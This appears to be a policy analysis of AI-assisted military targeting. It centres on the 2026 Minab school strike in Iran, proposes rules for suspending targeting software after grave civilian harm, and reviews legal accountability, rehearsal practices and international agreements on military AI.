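The idea resembles the "error budget" at some software companies, where engineers stop releasing new features once a service has failed too often. Hudson notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended re-testing or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its safety, reliability or legality. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences targeting, but would not require a pause.

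"Credible evidence" is a lower standard than "more likely than not", which makes sense for a temporary suspension because an assessment can take weeks, while software that proposes hundreds of targets a day could repeat the error within hours. The command could lift the suspension if the assessment cleared the system.

#### The military objection

Commanders can object that an enemy could trigger the rule on purpose by inventing a massacre or placing a command post beside a school. Pausing the software would also force staff to work by hand in the middle of a battle, and tired people might make more mistakes than the software.

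Reviewers can rule out most invented reports by requiring a reported strike to match one in their own records before a suspension begins. They would find it harder to rule out real strikes that the enemy provoked, so the suspension should cover only missions that could repeat the suspected error. For example, a command might stop using the software to propose buildings as targets but keep using it to track incoming missiles.

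Suspending the software may make civilians safer if commanders strike fewer targets and spend longer checking each one. But if they keep striking 400 targets a day from lists compiled hurriedly by hand, the suspension could lead to more deaths. A suspension therefore needs to limit the number of strikes as well as ban the tool.

#### How much harm should trigger a stop

Hudson does not define "grave". The thresholds below are illustrative.

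| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of deaths | Ten civilians probably died in one strike | Easy to explain | Rewards a low count, and counting takes time |
| Type of place | Any strike on a school or hospital that planners had not identified as one | Coordinates can establish it within hours | Misses families killed at home |
| Gap from the estimate | Deaths are at least five times the forecast | Reveals faulty forecasts | Staff can inflate their forecasts |
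| Rate of error | Eight misidentified targets in 3,000 strikes | Catches small errors that recur | Slow to react |

In the campaign against Islamic State, American forces needed approval from a higher authority for any strike likely to kill more than a set number of civilians. The Pentagon removed this limit from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. The limit applied before a strike, whereas a stop rule would apply afterwards, but under either, officers might treat any number below the limit as acceptable.

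A limit on the error rate also has to allow for chance. Suppose a command tolerates one misidentified target in every 1,000 strikes, so it expects three in 3,000. If it suspends the software at the eighth error, chance will cause a needless suspension about 1 per cent of the time. But if the true rate has tripled, the rule will lead to a suspension only about two times in three, and only after eight wrong strikes. At the pace of the first month in Iran, 3,000 strikes would take about a week.

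The type of place hit is probably the best trigger for an immediate stop, because the command can act on it without a body count or a theory about the cause. The error rate could be a second trigger, to catch mistakes that kill two or three people at a time. Neither trigger should require proof that AI was at fault, since the command may need the review to find out whether it was.

The review would be independent only if its members did not report to the commander who wanted to use the software again. Inspectors general already have staff with security clearances and could add engineers who had not worked for the supplier. They might have 72 hours to decide whether the fault could recur. If they could not tell, the software would not be used in similar missions, and the command would say publicly what it did not yet know and when it would issue its next statement.

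## The Minab school strike, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. Planners believed the building was part of a naval base. A rule automatically suspending the targeting software after a strike on a school that planners had failed to identify would have taken effect that day. The strike is the clearest test so far of how well a heavy user of military AI had prepared for a grave wartime error. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so many of the details come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

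### How a school stayed in the target data

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. According to The New York Times (2026), satellite images show that a fence went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The school also had a website for years, as Orenstein points out in the legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* (2026).

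The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the armed forces develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it sent its data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to set the coordinates for the strike. Those officers or others could have caught the error at five points.

1. **The analyst's note.** In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and flagged it. The note never reached the people who developed targets, because the systems involved did not share data, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times.
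2. **Routine updates.** When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against recent imagery. But the DIA had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.
3. **The no-strike list.** Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said that staff knew the list was out of date and that Hegseth's cuts ended their work on updating it. His account appears in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).
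4. **Approval.** Military databases displayed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.
5. **Legal review.** American doctrine includes a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process. Orenstein notes that a review based on the outdated label would not have revealed the error.

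These checks were less independent than they look. Only the analyst had compared the database entry with the building. The lawyer and the commander both relied on that entry, so their reviews added little protection if it was wrong.

Hegseth's staffing cuts can explain only part of the failure, because the analyst's note had already gone unnoticed for more than five years when he made them. But the cuts did remove people whose job was to find such errors. The danger was familiar from the Belgrade embassy bombing, after which Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin".

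### The morning of 28 February

The Associated Press reconstruction begins at about 9:40 a.m., when bombs started falling on Tehran. Once the news reached Minab, the school's staff decided to send the children home and began calling parents on landlines. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was coming. He heard the explosions about ten minutes after leaving.

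The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound.

Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school and when the staff called parents. Orenstein describes three impacts in rapid succession. He says the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first and called their parents, and that the second missile hit that room. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, describes two missiles hitting the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not establish the number. Staff may have called parents both before and after the first impact. If they first called soon after the news from Tehran, the school would have had up to an hour to empty the building.

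### How many people died

Airwars has produced the most careful count. It spent months identifying victims from open sources and has named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars estimates that another 95 to 111 people were injured.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, 28 February | At least 108 | Not stated |
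| Airwars | 157–168 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media, total soon after the strike | 168 | Not stated |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most |
| O'Connor, November | 156 | 120 |

The figure of 182 may come from treating an earlier total of 168 as the number of children, since Airwars has identified 34 adults among the dead. Outsiders could not easily check the official totals because Iran had shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and there was no public list of names when the Associated Press published its reconstruction in July. The Airwars range is the safest to use because it starts from named people.

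### What officials knew and what they said

The American military knew from the first reports that it had struck the area. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence "almost immediately" that a strike had hit the site of the school, though confirming Iran's claim took longer. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* quotes a CNN source who said officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened.

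| Date in 2026 | Inside the government | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | The military has early evidence of a strike on the school's site | Iran blames the United States |
| By about 7 March | Two damage reviews point to American responsibility | Trump says the strike "was done by Iran"; Hegseth says the Pentagon is investigating |
| March | Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, orders a formal inquiry under an outside officer | The New York Times reports the preliminary findings on 11 March |
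| April | The officer sends a report to Central Command | The Pentagon releases nothing |
| May | Central Command holds the report | Cooper says the inquiry is "coming to an end" |
| Late June | Central Command is still reviewing the findings | Trump says "I don't think it was us" |
| July | The DIA has still not received an order for a full review | Trump says an American mistake is "possible" |
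| October | Hegseth's advisers reportedly tell staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections | The findings remain unpublished |
| 26 November | | The findings remain unpublished |

Public evidence soon pointed to the United States. The investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking beside the school, ProPublica reported, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. Trump claimed that another country could have fired the missile, according to TIME (2026). In July he suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments could be "AI generated". Cooper went somewhat further than Trump, testifying that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

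Cohen's sources disagree about why the inquiry took so long. A US official said Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps. The official also said the inquiry replaced the DIA's usual review of all relevant intelligence. Another source said the inquiry and the review could have run at the same time, and that the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, the DIA had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and its director had lost his job.

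A complicated history could justify a long inquiry, but it does not explain why the government could not acknowledge the strike in the meantime. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month. Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers held back the Minab findings because of the elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). If that is accurate, the delay had a political motive by October, whatever caused it earlier.

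### The part played by Maven

The Maven Smart System was central to the American campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Anthropic's Claude model provided an extra "reasoning layer" within Maven, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

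AI also helped protect American crews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said it had cut the time to send threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

Maven's role in this particular strike is much less clear. Four things remain unknown:

- whether Maven proposed the school building as a target or only processed an entry that someone else had chosen;
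- whether its screen displayed the warning that the data was old;
- whether anyone used Claude on this target;
- how long a person looked at the target before approving it.

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human error. *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (Newser, 2026) reports that former officials took a similar view. The New York Times also noted that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets.

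Bloomberg gave AI a larger role in September, when it cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review and reported that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan's summary of the account, in a politically partisan newsletter, adds that the military had relied on an AI system for work that used to take human analysts hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported.

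These accounts can be reconciled. The false label predated the software's use in this war, so the software did not create it. But officers may have trusted the software's output enough to skip a check that would have revealed the error. Orenstein warned in March that a system like Maven might have "laundered" the old classification by making it look like a confident analytical finding. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures.

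Planners working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. Maven most likely contributed by increasing the number of targets that officers could approve for the first day, which left less attention for each one. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that targets are legitimate. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for Minab than for a moving target, because the base was a fixed site that officers could have studied for months before the war.

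### Whether the strike broke the law

Orenstein separates whether the United States violated humanitarian law from whether anyone committed a war crime. He considers the attack a violation of the principle of distinction on its face, because the school was a civilian building. The United States reads the rule more leniently and accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military as a defence. That defence depends on how carefully officers checked the target.

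The failure to verify the target could be a separate breach of the duty to take precautions. That duty requires doing "everything feasible", which Orenstein finds hard to reconcile with using data that was years out of date for a fixed site whose new use was visible in unclassified images. He also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that the duty to verify covers the accuracy and reliability of the AI system too. On that view, a commander who used Maven needed to know how it handled old entries.

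Lawyers disagree more about criminal guilt. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, generally requires intent and knowledge. Orenstein concludes that an error based on old data falls well short of that. Under the broader view in Lawfare, people who were reckless enough may be guilty of a war crime. Recklessness here means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, whereas negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed.

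The dispute is partly about how much authority past judgments have. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a "wilful" attack on civilians could include a reckless one. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes that such judgments make recklessness enough for a war crime under customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. In practice, the United States has followed the narrower view. After its attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but said nobody had committed a war crime, because the attack was unintentional.

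CNN's reporting on the bypassed warnings makes this disagreement more important. Orenstein wrote in March that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' actions without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The warnings CNN later described did not identify the building as a school, so they would not prove intent. But a commander who approves a target after seeing that its data is badly out of date has taken a known risk, which is closer to recklessness than an unnoticed mistake is.

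Orenstein considers dereliction of duty a more realistic charge. Prosecutors in an American court-martial would have to prove that an officer had a duty to check, knew or should have known about that duty, and failed to perform it, but not that the officer meant to hit a school. They would also have to link the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when several agencies shared the work. The offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so civilian officials and software suppliers could not be charged with it.

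In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined the available evidence on whether the strike violated humanitarian law. *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, which they published the next day, addressed American accountability. A published Pentagon report would help answer both questions, particularly if it showed who had seen the warnings.

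### What changed in targeting afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts now receive more open-source information about civilian activity, and officers follow stricter procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

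These changes address the right weakness and could save analysts many hours, as an invented example shows. Suppose a target list has 1,000 fixed sites, of which 20 have become civilian since the last review. If each site takes an analyst an hour to check, checking them all would take 25 analysts a 40-hour week. If the software flags 90 per cent of the changed sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, analysts have only 67 sites to check, which eight or nine people could do in a day. But the two civilian sites the software missed would remain on the list unless someone also checked the unflagged sites. The software also needs a source independent of the old entry, or it will have no inconsistency to detect.

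Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases. An analyst who spots an error on its screen must get the agency that owns the entry to change it, or planners using another system may later find the same false label. The 2019 note shows how easily that step can fail. One remedy would be to block any strike on a flagged site until the agency has confirmed or corrected the entry, and to make a named person responsible for replying.

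Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. The changes to Maven suggest that such features were technically possible, but the Pentagon ordered them only after a disaster. No public data shows how often the new flags catch a real error.

### Which preparations could have reduced the deaths

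The judgements in this table are inferences from press accounts. The Pentagon's report could change several of them.

| Step | What seems to have happened | Could it have reduced deaths that day? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to prepare for | Failed: officials knew the data was old, but the school stayed on the target list | Yes, by preventing the strike |
| Stopping the attack | Apparently absent: no account describes an attempt to halt or divert a missile | Perhaps, if someone had noticed in time |
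| Finding out what happened | Worked at first, but Central Command then restricted the results | Not at the school |
| Talking to the other side | Failed: Trump blamed Iran | Not at the school |
| Restraint | Absent: strikes continued at high speed | Not at the school |
| Protecting civilians | Partly worked: staff were sending children home | Yes, with a faster way out |
| Investigating and repairing | Incomplete: software changes but no published findings | No |

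An up-to-date no-strike list would probably have saved the most lives, and it required neither new AI nor Iran's cooperation. The United States chose when to start the war, and it could have postponed any target whose data it had not checked. Planners might object that checking every old entry would have lost them the advantage of surprise or given Iran's navy time to act. But attacking one unverified building on the first morning probably made little difference, since O'Connor cites a report that by July Cooper had told Washington the target list was "mostly exhausted", and Iran was still striking tankers in November.

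Removing the school from the target list would not have made its pupils safe, because the base was less than 100 yards away. The building would probably have been empty at night, so a night attack might have saved most of the victims even if the false label had remained. Planners who knew about the school could also have considered its hours and that Saturday is a school day in Iran.

The second opportunity was in Minab. The staff reacted sensibly to the news from Tehran, but waiting for parents kept children beside a military target and brought adults there too. If the staff had prepared to walk the pupils to a building farther away, they could have left without waiting for parents. At 50 metres a minute, a group that set off when state media announced the closures at 10:15 would have been 500 metres away by 10:25. Walking under attack is also dangerous, and nobody in Minab could be sure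 what the Americans would hit. Still, Iran's government knew that the school stood beside a base and could have arranged such a plan in peacetime, or moved the school, though its failure to do so did not reduce the attacker's duty to check.

A halt could have saved fewer people. Newer Tomahawks can receive a new target in flight, but someone would have had to notice the error while the missiles were in the air. If they arrived within seconds of one another, nobody could have assessed the first impact before the next. If they arrived several minutes apart, an officer watching the site might have been able to divert a later missile.

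The remaining steps could have protected people elsewhere in Iran. Once officers suspected that an old database entry had led them to hit a school, they had reason to suspend strikes on other targets with equally old data. Cohen reports that Central Command instead "locked down" what investigators learned from their interviews, although this information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. Nobody outside the military can say how many other targets had the same problem.

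An early admission would not have saved anyone at the school, but it might have made later talks easier. The Iranian team negotiating a pause in the war named itself "Minab 168".

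## Rehearsing the arrangements and checking who is bound by them

Before the Minab strike, the United States looked well prepared on paper. It had a no-strike list, a practice of checking old data against new imagery, and a detailed procedure for investigating civilian harm. Outsiders need measurements and rehearsals to find out whether such arrangements work. They also need to know which governments have made commitments to one another and how firm those commitments are.

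### Five things to measure

The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Sign | How to test it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until someone answers a crisis call | Call without warning, including at night and on public holidays | 95 per cent answered within two minutes, and a decision-maker on the line within 15 |
| Seconds until a halt order takes effect | Order a halt during training with inert missiles, time the slowest unit, then repeat with the radios jammed | No longer than the weapon needs between shots |
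| Age of target and no-strike data | Compare a random sample of entries with new imagery | No strike relies on an entry that nobody has checked for 90 days |
| Share of harm reports assessed on time | Count from the day each report arrives, and have outside reviewers reassess a sample | 90 per cent within 60 days |
| Staff in post | Compare the payroll with the plan | Every planned post filled |

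The average time since a database's entries were last checked can hide the entries most likely to be out of date. Suppose staff last checked 9,900 of 10,000 entries a month ago and the other 100 eight years ago. The average is then about two months, but any of those 100 could describe a building that has since become a school. A command should therefore also report the age of the entries that have gone longest without a check.

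A few successful tests are weak evidence that a crisis line is reliable. A line that fails one time in four would still pass ten tests in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Sixty passes in a row would be much better evidence, because even a line that fails only one time in 20 would do that less than 5 per cent of the time.

Staff can meet some of these targets without doing the work. An assessment cell can close its difficult cases on day 59, and a duty officer can answer the phone in ten seconds and leave the caller waiting for an hour. The outside reviewers therefore need to reassess some cases themselves, and the test of the crisis line should continue until the caller reaches someone who can give orders.

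A rival government can time responses on the crisis line because it is at the other end, and aid groups can record how quickly an army answers its emergency number. Only auditors with security clearances could time a halt or sample target data. Governments would be reluctant to publish exact halt times, which an enemy might exploit, but they could let auditors announce whether each type of weapon had passed.

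### Tabletop exercises, live tests and joint simulations

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imaginary crisis in a meeting room. This is cheap and quickly exposes confusion about authority, such as two offices that each expect the other to call Beijing. But it won't reveal a dead phone line, and participants tend to describe what they are supposed to do, which may be more than they could manage if woken at night by a real crisis.

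Live communications tests reveal broken lines and unstaffed desks. But a routine test message contains no bad news, so it gives little idea of whether the recipient would believe a real warning or dare to wake a minister.

The third kind of rehearsal brings rivals together. Sun calls for joint crisis simulations between the United States and China. In their paper on confidence-building measures, Shoker and colleagues also propose tabletop exercises, shared datasets and evaluations, and joint "red teaming", in which testers from different organisations try to make an AI system fail.

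A joint simulation could use the attack on the ferry. Each team would receive only the evidence its own government would have. The team playing the drone's owner would write a first message, and the other team would write down how it understood the message before seeing what the senders meant. The teams could then swap roles. Former officials in the Track II talks could try this first, since nothing they do commits their governments. The main limitation is that players may hide how their side would really respond, because a rival could use that knowledge later.

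Rivals have trained together before. In August 2010, NORAD and the Russian air force tracked an aircraft posing as a hijacked airliner over the Pacific, and fighters from each side took turns following it. The exercises stopped after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, even though the two sides then had more need to practise communicating.

Rehearsals can cause the accident they are meant to prepare for, as happened with the Hawaii alert and NORAD's false alarm of November 1979. They can also alarm a rival. In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. A government that plans to rehearse a halt across its whole drone fleet should therefore tell its rivals the date and mark every message as part of an exercise.

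#### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus, a British pandemic exercise, is a useful guide to what a rehearsal can achieve, although it involved neither AI nor a military crisis. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from central government, the health service and local emergency bodies responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Organisations had their own plans but no shared overview of who would do what, and social care could not have absorbed the patients whom hospitals would need to discharge.

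The exercise found serious weaknesses more than three years before COVID-19, but the government did not publish the report until October 2020. Evidence to Britain's public inquiry indicated that officials had completed only eight of the report's 22 recommendations by June of that year. Like the risk register that Mengesha and colleagues criticise, Cygnus wrongly assumed that the next pandemic would be influenza. Outsiders should ask what share of the last military exercise's recommendations the armed forces have carried out, and whether anyone has repeated the exercise to check.

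Organisers can also make an exercise too easy. In Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002, the retired general who played the enemy sank 16 ships in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the fleet and later restricted what he could do. Organisers would likewise learn little from a halt drill if every crew knew when the order was coming.

### What governments have signed

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that international discussion of military AI grew broader and deeper in 2025. But the resulting texts deal mostly with preventing incidents, and the most powerful states have joined few of them.

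| Text | Latest outcome | Who has joined | Binding? | What it offers once a crisis has begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Revised text of November 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, including the US but not China or Russia | No | Safeguards against failures, such as deactivation |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action* | February 2026 | 45 states, without the US, China or Russia | No | Incident reports, investigations, crisis communication |
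| General Assembly resolution 80/58 | Vote in December 2025, talks in June 2026 | 167 states in favour, 5 against, 5 abstaining | No | Nothing directly |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Mandate of November 2026 to draft an instrument | 128 states belong to the convention | Undecided | Undecided |

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which governments have held since 2023, produced the text that is most useful after an incident. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) invites states to keep audit trails and report incidents, and to consider using digital forensics and clear procedures for investigations. It also recommends tabletop exercises, visits to each other's facilities, and directories of contacts. But states would take the confidence-building measures only "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", and would only be "considering" arrangements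 for crisis communication.

Of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit, 35 signed the declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. By late February, 40 had signed, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document (RSIS, 2026). The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45.

The number of signatories matters less for a crisis channel than whether both sides of a likely confrontation have signed. Pakistan has signed without India, South Korea without North Korea, Ukraine without Russia, and Armenia without Azerbaijan. Greece and Turkey, which have long disputed airspace and waters in the Aegean, are a rare case in which both sides have signed. Every signatory can still keep better records and investigate its own errors without a partner.

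A country that refuses to sign a multilateral text may still make a bilateral promise on the same subject. China declined to support the 2024 summit's document mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. About two months later, Xi affirmed human control over those decisions in his meeting with Biden in Lima.

#### The General Assembly

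The General Assembly's resolution on military AI has much wider support. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations. Iran abstained, so none of the three states that went to war in February 2026 had voted for it. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but this time objected to an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

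The resolution mainly arranged three days of informal talks, which states held in Geneva in June 2026 and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants discussed measures ranging from exchanges of information to a binding ban on AI in targeting, but reached no consensus. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to send a written summary to the Assembly's autumn session.

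A second resolution from 2025 demands human control over the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons, so it is mainly a preventive measure. In committee, 115 states voted in favour, 44 abstained and eight voted against, including France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

#### The weapons convention

The CCW is the only one of these processes that could soon produce a treaty. Before its review conference in November 2026, Peru's ambassador proposed that states negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, with 15 days of talks a year. Løvold (2026) also reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had just voted for a related UN resolution.

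However, the convention works by consensus, and the proposal grew weaker over the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a supporter of a treaty, reports that the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on the last morning, the draft still called on states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the wording was only that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

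An expert group will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will states decide whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. It had counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

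### First steps or a substitute for law

Supporters of voluntary measures can argue that governments adopt them sooner than binding ones, and that the states with the most advanced weapons may accept nothing else. The code for unplanned encounters at sea is not binding, yet American and Chinese warships practised using it together off Florida in November 2015. States have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014 and have yet to start negotiating a treaty.

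The case for preparedness is stronger than the case for limits on weapons. The Dutch defence minister said at A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", Dawn reports. In that situation, each state does better by ignoring a limit, whatever its rival does, so a promise alone is unlikely to last. But a reliable halt order protects a state's own pilots even if its rival has none. A hotline needs both sides, but when one calls about an accident, the other usually has good reason to answer.

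The ICRC makes the leading case for binding rules. Before the review conference, ICRC (2026) urged states to use it to start negotiating a new protocol, and argued that earlier talks had laid the foundation. After the conference, the ICRC repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Treaties are also harder to abandon than voluntary pledges, which a government can drop overnight, even in the middle of a battle. A state that leaves the CCW must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over.

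American policy is evidence for this side of the argument. The United States endorsed the first two REAIM documents but not the third, and it turned against the General Assembly's resolution within a year. At the CCW conference it said it preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST, but by then it had declined to support the two newest voluntary texts.

Some critics argue that voluntary measures obstruct a treaty by letting governments appear responsible without accepting obligations. This is plausible for the United States, which launched the Political Declaration and then resisted binding rules. But it explains Russia's behaviour poorly. Russia opposed a treaty without having joined either the declaration or the REAIM documents, so weaker voluntary texts would probably not have changed its vote.

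Binding rules have also failed. American law required the Pentagon to run its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence but did not prevent deep cuts to the centre's staff. Five NATO members that border Russia left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026. Løvold wants states to pursue rules on AI weapons outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban did in the 1990s. Such a treaty could be strict, but it would probably not bind Russia or the United States.

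Binding rules would add most when they require one country to act for another's benefit. A government has its own reasons to keep its weapons under control, but fewer to investigate the deaths of foreigners or compensate their families. The CCW already has rules of this kind in its fifth protocol, from 2003, which deals with unexploded munitions left behind after a war. It requires parties to clear them from territory they control, to record, as far as practicable, what they fired, and to share that information afterwards. The United States, Russia and China have joined.

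The expert group could write similar duties for AI, such as preserving the logs after a suspected error, notifying the affected state and helping the injured. None of these would ban a weapon, so they might meet less resistance than the prohibitions that Russia rejected. But phrases like "as far as practicable" would give governments plenty of excuses for not complying. A one-hour deadline for the first notice would leave fewer, because the affected state could check whether it was met.
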